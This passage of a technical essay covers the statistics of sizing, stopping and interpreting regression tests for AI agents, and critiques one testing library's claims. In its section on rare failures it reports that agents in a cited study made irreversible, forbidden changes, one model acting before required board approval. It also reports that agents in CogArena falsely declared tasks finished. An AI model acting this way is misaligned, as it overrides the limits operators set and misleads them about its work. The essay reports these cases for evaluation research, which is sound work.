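The algorithm's minimum of k + 5 trials hides most of these problems. In the worked example, which has ten calibration runs, the minimum raises the number of trials from five to 15, and the margin then raises it to 22. With the same error rates and distance, any total variance below about 0.3 also gives 22 trials. Every agent that Bhardwaj's definitions class as "stable" or "moderate" is in that range, so calibration doesn't change the answer for those agents. The released code uses higher thresholds for these classes, so some agents it classes as stable would need more than 22 trials.

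With the 22 attempts per version that the algorithm recommends, a one-sided test has about 50% power to detect a shift of half the standard deviation of a single measurement, rather than the 90% stated in the theorem.

The minimum is also lower when the team has done fewer calibration runs and so knows less, which is when a safety margin should be larger. It is 22 trials after ten runs, 17 after five, and 15 after three. The library's documentation gives 17 trials as an example of what the algorithm might recommend after ten calibration runs, 83% fewer than a fixed 100 trials. Under the published algorithm, the recommendation after ten runs can't be below 22, and 17 is the minimum after five.

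### An experiment without regressions

Bhardwaj tested the library on online shopping, customer support and code generation agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4-Maverick. The experiment compared five methods on ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions each.

| Method | Mean trials | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | 0% |
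| Sequential pass/fail test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| The same, with calibrated budget | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored records | 0 | 94% |

Every agent passed every trial, and Bhardwaj introduced no regressions, though experiments with deliberate ones were in preparation. The 0% power of the pass/fail methods therefore only means that the pass rate did not change. The 86% for fingerprints is also hard to interpret, because the experiment did not specify a change to detect. If the compared attempts came from the same unchanged agent, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate.

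The experiment also provides little evidence about calibration. Adding the budget step left the mean number of trials at 20.3 and lowered the mean cost from $0.059 to $0.058. The algorithm's minimum for ten calibration runs is 22 trials, so the sequential rule, which stops a test once the evidence is strong enough, had apparently ended most tests before the budget could affect them. The 78% saving of the sequential pass/fail test also came from this rule, not from the variance estimate.

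The result of zero trials for the full system conflicts with Bhardwaj's own correct observation that checking a new version for regressions requires running it. Stored records can replace new runs of the baseline, but they contain no data on a candidate that has never run.

Behaviour could vary a lot in an earlier part of the study, which covered 5,250 attempts by five models. Mistral-Large-3 used 561 tokens per attempt on average, with a standard deviation of 346, and Llama-4-Maverick used 106, with a standard deviation of 20. But each figure combines three scenarios and seven experimental configurations, so it includes differences between tasks as well as run-to-run variance. A team that used one of these figures to size a test on a single scenario would probably plan too many trials. The attempts were also very short by the standards of coding agents, so a team can't use these numbers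 to plan tests on longer tasks.

### Sizing a test from a calibration run

Measuring each scenario's noise and giving noisier scenarios more trials is a sound general approach, and so is using a safety margin that shrinks as the pilot grows. For this to work, the team has to estimate the variance of the measurement it will test, in that measurement's own units, and use that estimate once.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new prompt changes the number of steps an agent takes on one task. In ten calibration attempts, the standard deviation is 6 steps, and a change of 4 steps would matter. The ordinary formula gives

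n = 2 × 36 × 7.85 / 16 = 35.3

Multiplying by 1.67 for 80% assurance and rounding up gives 60 attempts per version. With 22 attempts per version, the test would have about 60% power even if the pilot's estimate were exactly right. The team should then analyse the new attempts with a t-test.

Step counts, token counts and cost are useful measures when an agent passes nearly every time, because the pass rate then has little room to improve. But a change in them is not necessarily a regression, since an agent that uses fewer steps may have become more efficient. A team that blocks releases based on these measures should decide in advance which direction is bad and how large a change matters.

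Another good idea in AgentAssay is a third verdict, "inconclusive", which the library returns instead of "pass" or "fail" when there are too few trials to decide. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that has to succeed at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% pass rate is still inconclusive after 100 trials but becomes a pass after 200, when the lower end of the interval is just above 85%. Without the third verdict, a team whose pilot underestimated the variance may mistake a test with too little power for evidence that nothing changed.

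If a pass/fail pilot has no failures, its estimated variance is zero, and multiplying that by any safety factor still gives zero. An agent that fails 10% of the time would pass all ten calibration attempts 35% of the time.

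## Adjusting the number of trials while the test runs

A team can decide during the test how many more trials it needs instead of fixing the number in advance. This can save trials when the difference is obvious, and it lets the team add trials if the pilot underestimated the variance. But the most natural method, checking the result after every run and stopping once it is significant, raises the false alarm rate far above the stated 5%.

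### Why stopping at the first significant result fails

Suppose a developer compares two identical versions of the agent in the running example, knows σ, and tests the difference at the 5% level after every suite run. With nine runs per version, and so nine tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 18.5%. This is less than nine times 5% because each test reuses the data from the one before. The probability rises to 25% with 20 tests and 32% with 50. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

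Extending the test just once also raises the false-alarm rate. If the developer runs each version nine times, finds nothing, and adds another nine runs to the same data, the rate is 8.3%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, call this p-hacking and warn that it is common.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The number and timing of the looks must be planned in advance. The stricter threshold requires about 30% more trials if the test runs to the end, but a large difference will usually end it early.

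Automated monitoring makes the problem worse because a dashboard can test after every observation. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied systems in which one language model continuously grades another's output. A common way to check the grader is to compare its recent scores with human ones, using a z-test at the 5% level after each new score. On streams where nothing changed, this check raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

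### Stein's two-stage procedure

A team that doesn't know σ can run part of the test, estimate σ from those trials, and then set the total number of trials. Stein gave an exact version of this method in *A Two-Sample Test for a Linear Hypothesis* (1945). It guarantees the test's power even when the variance is unknown. Dantzig had proved in 1940 that no test with a fixed number of trials can do this, as Bartroff and Lai explain in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design* (2011).

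Stein's procedure for two equally noisy versions has three steps:

1. Run each version m times and calculate the pooled standard deviation s₁, which has ν = 2(m − 1) degrees of freedom.
2. Set the total number of runs per version to n = 2s₁²(t₁₋α/₂,ν + t₁₋β,ν)² / Δ², rounded up, or to m if that is larger.
3. Complete the n runs and divide the difference between the two overall means by s₁√(2/n). Report a change if the result exceeds t₁₋α/₂,ν in either direction.

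With five runs per version and s₁ = 1.5 points, the t values are 2.306 and 0.889. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 12 runs per version, so each version needs seven more. If s₁ had been 2.7 points, each version would have needed 38 runs in total.

The second step uses the same formula as the simpler average-power margin for a pilot, but the third step is new. It calculates the means from all the runs and the standard deviation from only the first stage. For normally distributed scores, the sample mean and sample variance are independent, so you can't tell from s₁, or from the n it determines, whether the difference between the means is too high or too low. The error in that difference, divided by s₁√(2/n), therefore follows an exact t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, whatever σ is.

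The second step ensures the test's power by making n large enough that Δ is at least t₁₋α/₂,ν + t₁₋β,ν estimated standard errors. The test then misses a true improvement of Δ only if the observed difference falls more than t₁₋β,ν standard errors below Δ, which happens with probability at most β. If σ is large, s₁ tends to be large too, and the procedure requires more runs.

These guarantees are averages over all the first stages the team might have had. If σ is 1.5 points but the first five runs give s₁ = 1.0, the test stops at six runs per version and has a false-alarm rate of about 12%. If they give s₁ = 2.0, the test takes 21 runs per version and the rate is about 0.2%. The average over all possible first stages is exactly 5%, but the team can't tell whether its own s₁ was too low or too high.

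The final test also ignores what the later runs show about the variance. In the 12-run example, the seven later runs of each version would add 14 degrees of freedom. With a first stage of five runs per version, the test needs on average about 30% more runs than it would with a known σ. With a first stage of ten, it needs 12% more. The textbook *Sequential Statistics* notes that the expected sample size is close to the known-variance size when the variance and the first stage are both large.

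Stein's procedure assumes that scores are normally distributed. Blumenthal and Govindarajulu (1977), in *Robustness of Stein's Two-Staged Procedure for Mixtures of Normal Populations*, found it quite robust when the data mix two normal distributions with different means, as they might if some suite runs use a busy server. For data far from normal, *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) multiplies the first-stage variance by a safety factor, which requires some knowledge of how heavy the tails are.

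### Internal pilots

Most statisticians prefer to keep the discarded information. In an internal pilot, which Wittes and Brittain proposed in 1990, the team runs the first part of the test, re-estimates the variance, recalculates n, and finishes with an ordinary t-test on all the data. Because the early runs are included in that test, the pilot requires no extra runs. In the running example, five runs per version with s₁ = 1.5 points lead to a total of nine or ten.

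Adjusting the number of trials this way slightly raises the false-alarm rate. When the first runs happen to vary little, the test ends early, and those runs make the final variance estimate too small. When the first runs vary widely, the test continues and later runs dilute the error. Bartroff and Lai simulated a cholesterol trial with five patients per group in the first stage, a one-sided α of 5% and a target power of 95%. A fixed test needed 9 patients per group if the true standard deviation was as expected, and 31 if it was twice as large. The table includes three versions of the internal pilot and Bartroff and Lai's own three-stage test, which can stop early and never exceeds 31 patients per group.

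| Method | False alarms, expected σ | Power, expected σ | Mean size per group | False alarms, doubled σ | Power, doubled σ | Mean size per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | 5.0% | 96.6% | 10.1 | 5.0% | 95.2% | 38.1 |
| Wittes and Brittain | 5.4% | 98.0% | 10.1 | 5.5% | 89.1% | 38.2 |
| Birkett and Day | 6.0% | 95.8% | 10.1 | 5.5% | 91.3% | 38.2 |
| Denne and Jennison | 5.6% | 96.4% | 10.3 | 4.6% | 92.9% | 30.7 |
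| Bartroff and Lai | 4.0% | 97.8% | 9.4 | 5.0% | 91.9% | 22.1 |

Only Stein's test met its targets for both false alarms and power exactly, but the internal pilots came within one percentage point on false alarms and six on power. A false-alarm rate of 5.5% instead of 5% matters little for a release decision, but the lack of an upper limit on sample size is a bigger problem. When the standard deviation was ten times the expected value, Stein's test and two of the internal pilots averaged about 940 patients per group. A team should therefore set a maximum number of trials in advance and accept lower power if the test reaches that maximum.

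Drug regulators prefer that nobody sees the difference between the groups when the sample size is adjusted mid-trial, so trial statisticians often estimate the variance from all the scores together, without knowing which group each belongs to. Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, found that adjusting the sample size this way raised a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5% by 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points when the first stage had fewer than ten patients per group, and hardly at all with more. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* reports a simulation in which the highest false-alarm rate was 5.64% instead of 5%, and testing at 4.38% corrected it.

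Blinding works less well for agents than for drugs. If the versions really differ by δ, mixing their scores inflates the variance by δ²m/(4m − 2), where m is the number of first-stage runs per version. The inflation is negligible for the small effects typical of medicine. In the running example, a 2-point difference and five runs per version add 1.11 to a variance of 2.25, which raises the required number of runs from 9 to 14. Posch and colleagues also examine a rule that subtracts the expected inflation. A software team can more easily use a script that calculates the variance within each version and prints only the pooled figure.

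It is important to choose n without using the observed difference. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that re-estimating n after seeing the difference can double the false-alarm rate if the final test doesn't correct for it. Corrected methods can still lack power. Bartroff and Lai simulated three such methods that aimed for 80% power and used the first-stage difference to choose the second-stage size. When the true difference was 0.375 standard deviations, their power was only 48% to 50%, because an unlucky first stage often ended the test.

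Internal pilots also work for pass/fail outcomes, where the variance depends on the success rate. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a method that re-estimates only the combined success rate of both groups. Suppose a team expects an average success rate of 85% and wants to detect a 10-point fall with a one-sided α of 0.05 and 90% power. It needs about 220 attempts per version. If the first 50 attempts at each version show a combined rate of 70%, the team should raise the total to about 360 per version.

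### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, also from 1945, adjusts the number of trials based on the results, rather than just the noise as Stein's procedure and the internal pilot do. After every attempt, it compares how probable the data would be under two specific hypotheses.

In the refund scenario, the two hypotheses are that the new version still succeeds 90% of the time and that it has fallen to 80%. A success is 0.8/0.9 times as likely under the lower rate, and a failure is 0.2/0.1, or twice, as likely. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

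success: ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693

One failure raises the sum nearly as much as six successes lower it. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the developer stops and accepts the new version if the sum falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, or stops and reports a regression if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. Starting from zero, 20 straight successes are enough to accept the version, and five straight failures are enough to reject it.

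The sum reaches the upper limit when the results are at least 18 times as probable under the lower rate as they would be if the agent still succeeded 90% of the time. A regressed agent reaches the limit in about 90% of tests, so an unchanged one reaches it in at most 90%/18, or 5%. This holds whenever the sum crosses the limit, so checking after each attempt doesn't raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

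The expected number of attempts is the average sum at the end of the test divided by the average change per attempt. If the true rate is still 90%, the sum falls by 0.0367 per attempt and ends at −1.99 on average, which takes 54 attempts. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the sum rises by 0.0444 per attempt and ends at 2.38, which also takes 54. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 102 against a known baseline. Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 attempts for the same case, but the formula printed with the second figure gives 54.

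*ConSol* (2025) notes that no test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average than Wald's test at either of the two success rates. The paper uses Wald's test for a different problem, deciding how many answers to sample from a language model before settling on the most consistent one. The test saves fewer attempts when the true rate is between those two. At a success rate of 85.5%, where the sum doesn't tend to rise or fall, the test takes about 80 attempts on average, and an individual test can run well past 102.

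The main weakness for regression testing is that the baseline rate has to be known. If the baseline is assumed to be 90% but the current version's true success rate is 88%, the test will report a regression in an identical candidate roughly 15% of the time. If the true rate is 85%, it will do so about half the time. Errors of this size are common, since a baseline measured on 100 attempts has a standard error of 3 points. The test suits a scenario with a long and stable record, or a contractual requirement such as "at least 90%", where the limit is chosen rather than estimated.

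Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two unknown success rates. They work with robots, whose trials are slow and need people to reset the scene. The evaluator sets α and a maximum number of trials, and after each pair of trials STEP uses the two success counts to decide whether to continue. It limits the false-alarm rate whatever the baseline success rate, and it gives no verdict if the evidence is still weak at the maximum. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), also on robots, reports savings of 25% to 35% compared with a fixed batch of 2,000 simulated evaluations.

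### Tests valid at any stopping time

Some teams can't set a maximum number of trials or a schedule because they monitor an agent indefinitely, or because a manager may ask for the result on any day. They can use tests whose false-alarm rate holds no matter when or why the team stops testing.

These tests work like a betting game. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the null hypothesis on each result. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality says that the chance of such bets ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reporting a change when the money reaches 1/α therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, even if the developer checks the total after every attempt. Statisticians call this running total an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid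 guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends only on expected values, so an auditor can also choose what to test next based on earlier results.

In the refund scenario, the developer could run both versions in pairs and ignore pairs with the same outcome. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to succeed in any remaining pair. For each of these pairs, the developer bets 40% of the money that the current version is the one that succeeds. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.4 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.6, so nine correct bets in a row turn one dollar into more than 20.

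If the candidate's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, the sequential test takes about 160 pairs on average, without any knowledge of the baseline. A fixed test with 90% power takes 217 attempts per version. But some runs of the sequential test take much longer than average, and if the developer stops at 217 pairs, its power is just under 80%. If the versions are equally good, the test usually never ends by itself. Being able to stop at any time therefore reduces power somewhat, and a team still needs to set a limit on the number of pairs.

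### Anytime-valid evaluation of language models

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. The paper's method, BB-EDGE, updates its bets after each complete run and keeps the chance of ever reporting any false difference between two models below 5%.

The test should wait for complete runs because two models with equal averages can have different strengths. A test that checks results after every question may stop just after a series of questions that suit one model. BB-EDGE bets the same amount on every question for the same reason. Unequal bets could win overall even when the averages are equal, if one model is better on the questions with larger bets and worse on the rest. In simulations, an existing method that treats questions as a random stream reported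 false differences between models with equal averages but different strengths.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs among ten small open models after two runs. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six runs. On ACEBench, which tests multi-step use of tools, BB-EDGE identified the top four models after four runs, compared with 17. These comparisons are with other anytime-valid methods, not with a fixed test.

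For the running example, the paper's formula implies about ten suite runs per version on average to detect a 2-point difference, and two or three if the true difference is 5 points. The fixed test takes nine runs, so this method saves runs mainly when the true difference is larger than the one the team planned for.

The method is this efficient only if results on different tasks are independent within a run. If a slow server can affect many tasks at once, Gao and colleagues recommend treating the whole run as one observation. The method then assumes only that a run's score lies between 0% and 100%, so a 2-point advantage can increase the money by at most about 1% per run, and reaching 20 dollars would take more than 300 runs. When tasks share disturbances and the difference to detect is small, an internal pilot is much better because it uses the observed spread of the suite scores.

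*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses betting to estimate one model's accuracy from as few questions as possible. The method tests every possible accuracy at once and keeps those the data have not ruled out. The resulting interval remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. The method also uses older models' results to choose the most informative questions. Picking questions at random sometimes worked better, partly because questions that are very unlikely to be selected force the bets to be small.

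Li runs two betting tests at once, one on the product's scores and one on the grading model's repeated scores on a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Only a change in the grader can affect the second test. When the grader switched to a newer model version, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs.

A stopping rule can also aim for precision without controlling false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*, ends an evaluation when the credible interval around a score (97% by default) is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. That is accurate enough to describe what a model can do but too coarse for a regression test that has to detect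 a 2-point change. The rule also does not control how often two identical versions would appear to differ.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the team must know or fix beforehand | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's procedure | Δ, the size of the first stage, and that both versions are equally noisy | Exactly α for normal scores | At least as planned, whatever σ is, if there is no maximum |
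| Internal pilot | Δ, the size of the first stage, and usually a maximum | Slightly above α after a small first stage | Close to the plan unless the test reaches its maximum |
| Wald's test | The baseline success rate and the lower rate to detect | About α if the baseline is right | About 1 − β at the lower rate |
| Anytime-valid test | The range of possible outcomes and which results are independent | At most α, whenever the team stops | Depends on how long the team continues |

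The internal pilot is usually the best choice for comparing two versions on a full suite. It needs no earlier estimate of σ, ends with a familiar t-test, and requires only one pause. Wald's test needs the fewest trials on average for a single scenario with a well-known baseline, and anytime-valid tests are best for continuous monitoring.

Sequential tests also take longer, because they have to wait for results when agents could be making hundreds of attempts in parallel. Checking after every batch of ten or twenty attempts is a good compromise, and it preserves the error rates of Wald's test and the betting tests. The team should wait for the whole batch to finish before checking. If failed attempts tend to run until they hit a time limit, the first results will be mostly successes, and a test that counts them immediately may accept a version that has become worse.

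## Outcomes and trials that break the standard formula

The sample-size formula assumes a sensible estimate of the variance, roughly normal averages, independent trials, and a usable result from each trial. Agent tests can break any of these assumptions.

### Pilots with no failures

Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly in all ten attempts of a pilot. The estimated variance, p̂(1 − p̂), is zero, so the formula asks for zero trials. But an agent with failure rate q passes n attempts in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit for the failure rate:

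q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts the limit is 25.9%, so the developer should plan for the range of failure rates that the pilot allows. Detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate, with a one-sided α of 0.05 and 90% power, takes 80 attempts per version if the agent's true failure rate is zero, and 364 if it is 26%. A team with good reason to expect a 5% failure rate could initially plan for 153 attempts per version and use an internal pilot to correct that number.

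*evalpower*, a Python library for pass/fail results, calculates exact limits of this kind. After 16 attempts without a failure, the usual interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width, while the exact two-sided interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 20.6%. The library does not use the popular "rule of three", which puts the one-sided limit at 3/n, because that limit is about 8 percentage points too high at n = 7.

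Exact intervals are usually a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a good alternative:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an agent passes all ten trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is 27.8% with the Wilson interval (z = 1.96) and 30.8% with the exact two-sided interval.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the usual interval fails. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal.) They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0% and 100%, where the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true accuracy. When every accuracy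 is equally likely, every possible score is too, so the chance of scoring 0% or 100% is 2 in 101 with 100 questions and 2 in 11 with ten. With ten questions, the usual interval can therefore contain the true accuracy at most 82% of the time.

The Wilson interval did well at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The simulation also drew its accuracies with equal probability, so the Bayesian interval was almost certain to do well. When Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies differently, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the usual interval.

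Small samples also distort comparisons. Suppose the current version passes ten of ten attempts and the candidate passes seven of ten. By the usual formula, the difference is 2.07 standard errors from zero, which looks significant. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split three failures this unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.21. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious and recommend a Bayesian comparison, which here gives a 95.5% probability that the current version is better. But their method assumes before the test that the two success rates are unrelated. That is an odd assumption for two versions of one agent, and it probably makes 95.5% too high. With so few results, running more attempts will help more than changing the test.

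### Failures too rare to see

A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% doubles the number of failures users encounter, but detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,300 attempts per version. With that many attempts, the developer can expect 23 failures from one version and 46 from the other. Power depends on these counts, so rarer failures require more attempts.

| Failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Attempts per version to detect a doubling (two-sided α = 0.05, 80% power) |
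|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 199 |
| 5% | 59 | 435 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,319 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,511 |

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), the study behind *evalpower*, measured how often a single attempt misses a harmful failure. Nine models made 2,128 attempts at 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems. Each attempt started with a fresh database, and a program compared its contents before and after to find damage, meaning irreversible changes outside the agent's task. No model caused damage on every attempt at any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the development phase, a single attempt showed no damage 80% of the time on average. For three models held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, based on only five combinations.

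Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on one task. It was supposed to wait for a board's approval before changing anything, but it made forbidden changes in 5 of 32 attempts. At that rate, a developer who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and one who ran it four times would still miss it slightly more than half the time. A developer would need 18 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

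The 80% figure is probably too low because it covers only combinations that caused damage at least once in eight attempts. This caps each one's estimated miss rate at 87.5% and leaves out many combinations that fail more rarely. Khurdi also designed the tasks to go wrong some of the time, so the study doesn't measure how common such failures are in everyday use.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if no failure appears, the lower end of an exact interval for the failure rate is zero. Sampling alone therefore can't distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one. It also can't show that a new version has made a rare failure rarer unless the baseline failure rate is very well measured.

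Production logs can supply such a baseline. If a team knows from its logs that the current version fails 1% of the time, it needs only about 1,000 attempts with the candidate to detect a rise to 2%, provided the test resembles production.

A team can also concentrate its attempts on inputs where failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for mathematics problems generated from templates, where about 82% of one small model's failures occurred with particular values, such as a fraction of 2/7. The team should test both versions on the same set of inputs. The observed failure rates apply only to that set unless the team reweights the results, and the set may miss new failures on inputs that the old version handled well.

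### Costs, tokens and running times

Most attempts at a task cost a moderate amount, but a few cost far more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

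For costs it is convenient to express the difference to detect as a percentage. If CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and δ is the relative change, the formula becomes

n = 2 × CV² × (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 60% of the mean, detecting a 10% change takes about 565 trials per version. Averages over that many trials are close enough to normal for a t-test, but small pilots give unreliable estimates of the variance. If costs follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normal) with this spread, a variance estimate from ten trials has a standard error of about 100% of the true variance, compared with 47% for normal data. Safety margins based on the chi-squared interval, which assumes normal data, are then too small.

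The margins work again if the developer analyses the logarithm of each cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) provides evidence that this scale suits coding agents. Smékal ran the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 12 descriptions of each task, three thinking settings and 15 repeats, or 2,700 runs in total. The spread in dollars grew almost exactly in proportion to the average cost, so on a log scale it was about the same for cheap and expensive settings. The median geometric standard deviation was 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. Among four runs with this spread, the most expensive would on average cost about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues found.

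For a 10% increase in the cost of one task, the log-scale formula gives

n = 2 × (ln 1.34)² × 7.85 / (ln 1.1)² = 148

or about 150 trials per version. Larger changes are much easier to detect. Reducing a full task description to a short user story raised costs by 30% on average in Smékal's experiment, and detecting an increase of that size on one task takes 20 runs of each version. Fifteen runs can detect only a 35% increase at a single setting, so the study had to pool its tasks and thinking settings. The increase ranged from 13% to 115% depending on the task, and five tasks are too few to predict it for a sixth.

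A test on the logarithms of costs compares geometric means, but the total bill depends on the ordinary mean, which can move in the opposite direction. Suppose a new version makes 97% of runs 10% cheaper but gets stuck in a loop in the other 3%, which then cost ten times the old amount. The bill rises by 17%, but the geometric mean falls by 3% and the median by almost 10%, so a test on logs or medians would favour the more expensive version.

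A team that cares about its bill should therefore test the mean, even though that takes more trials. How many more depends on the skew. A log-scale test needs only about 15% fewer trials if the standard deviation is 60% of the mean, but about 60% fewer if it is twice the mean. For log-normal costs, comparing medians takes about 57% more trials than comparing log-scale averages, though medians are less sensitive to a few extreme values. Medians also still work when some attempts hit a time limit and their full cost is unknown, as long as fewer than half do. A developer worried about runaway attempts can count how many exceed a budget, which turns cost into a pass/fail outcome.

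### Trials that are not independent

Suppose trials on the same server have a correlation of 0.1. By the design-effect formula, twenty of them provide about as much information as seven independent trials, and a thousand provide less than ten independent trials would.

Shared conditions distort a comparison most when they coincide with the change under test. Suppose a developer runs the current version nine times on Monday and an identical copy nine times on Tuesday. The suite runs have the usual σ of 1.5 points, but all scores from the same day also shift together by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A t-test would then falsely report a change more than a third of the time, and with 36 runs per version it would do so more than 60% of the time. Running both versions on each day and comparing them within days cancels the shift.

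If the software caches complete responses and returns them for repeated prompts, twenty identical trials provide no more information than one. Caching only the processed prompt is harmless because the model still generates a new response. Files and notes left over from earlier attempts also make trials dependent on each other. In Khurdi's study, every attempt had its own database, and repeated set-ups, when checked, differed only in their timestamps.

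The model can also change during a test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for more than four months by requesting one token and recording its probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one change per endpoint every 20 months. At that rate, a two-week test would have roughly a 2% chance of spanning a change. The chance that a model had changed since a year-old baseline was measured would be over 40%. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint in tokens, but it requires the provider to supply the probabilities.

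Dependence can also arise within one long attempt. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had four inexpensive models complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser, ten times each. They tested whether each session's responses showed patterns familiar from human participants. An agent sees its own earlier actions and easily settles into repeating them, so consecutive responses can be strongly correlated. The correlation was near zero in the median case but reached 0.75 at the 90th percentile. For a series where each response depends mainly on the one before, the effective number of trials is

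n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is here the correlation between consecutive responses. At 0.75, 100 responses are worth about 14.

Fernandez and colleagues checked this correction against a block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive responses to preserve their dependence. Repeating all 920 tests this way changed only 5.5% of the grades and left the models' ranking unchanged. The formula was too strict, since 26 of the grades that relied on it rose and none fell. But for a paired test that had ignored the dependence, the original p-values were typically 2.4 times too small. A developer comparing two versions can avoid these corrections by giving each session one score and counting it as one trial.

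Some tests in *CogArena* also had far too few trials. In a set of moral dilemmas, people spare law-abiding pedestrians 68% of the time. Detecting a preference of that size takes about 50 trials, but the test has only six. To pass, an agent must make the lawful choice all six times, which an agent with the human preference would do only 10% of the time. Another test had four trials, and even four matching choices give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, so it could never reach significance and the researchers removed it. A developer who runs each version of an agent three times has the same problem, because a two-sided Fisher's test gives p = 0.10 even if one version always passes and the other always fails. Reaching significance takes at least four runs per version.

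### Crashed and unfinished attempts

An attempt that crashes or runs out of time is hard to score as a pass or a fail. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a group of agents that test a car's infotainment system by reading and tapping its screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents ran six test scenarios five times each and reached the correct verdict in 24 of the 30 runs. Four of the other six runs ended in an error, usually because an agent had used up its retries or steps, and two reported a bug that didn't exist.

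In five of the six scenarios Azevedo and colleagues tested, completed runs agreed and any variation came from unfinished runs. In the sixth, which involved a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus, one run gave the correct verdict, two reported a false bug and two ended in errors. This contradicts their conclusion that completed runs always agree.

How errors are counted affects both the score and the sample size. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 80%, while excluding them gives 92%. Excluding them also lowers the pass/fail variance, p(1 − p), from 0.16 to 0.07, so the formula would require less than half as many trials.

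Excluding errors can also make a version look better than it is. The study compared the group of agents with a single agent on 30 scenarios and reported first-pass accuracies of 54.5% and 40.0%. But these figures leave out the eight scenarios in which the group had errors. The single agent had no errors, and each reached the correct verdict in 12 of the 30 scenarios. The group's explicit errors may still be more useful to an engineer than false bug reports, but that advantage is separate from accuracy.

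*CogArena* had even more unfinished sessions. Only 167 of 400 passed every completion check, and most of the others stopped because the agent wrongly declared the experiment finished. When every session counted, one Qwen model came last with an average score of 26.4, against 36.1 for GPT-5.4-nano. Among sessions with enough data to measure, the Qwen model scored higher than GPT-5.4-nano, 48.3 to 45.7.

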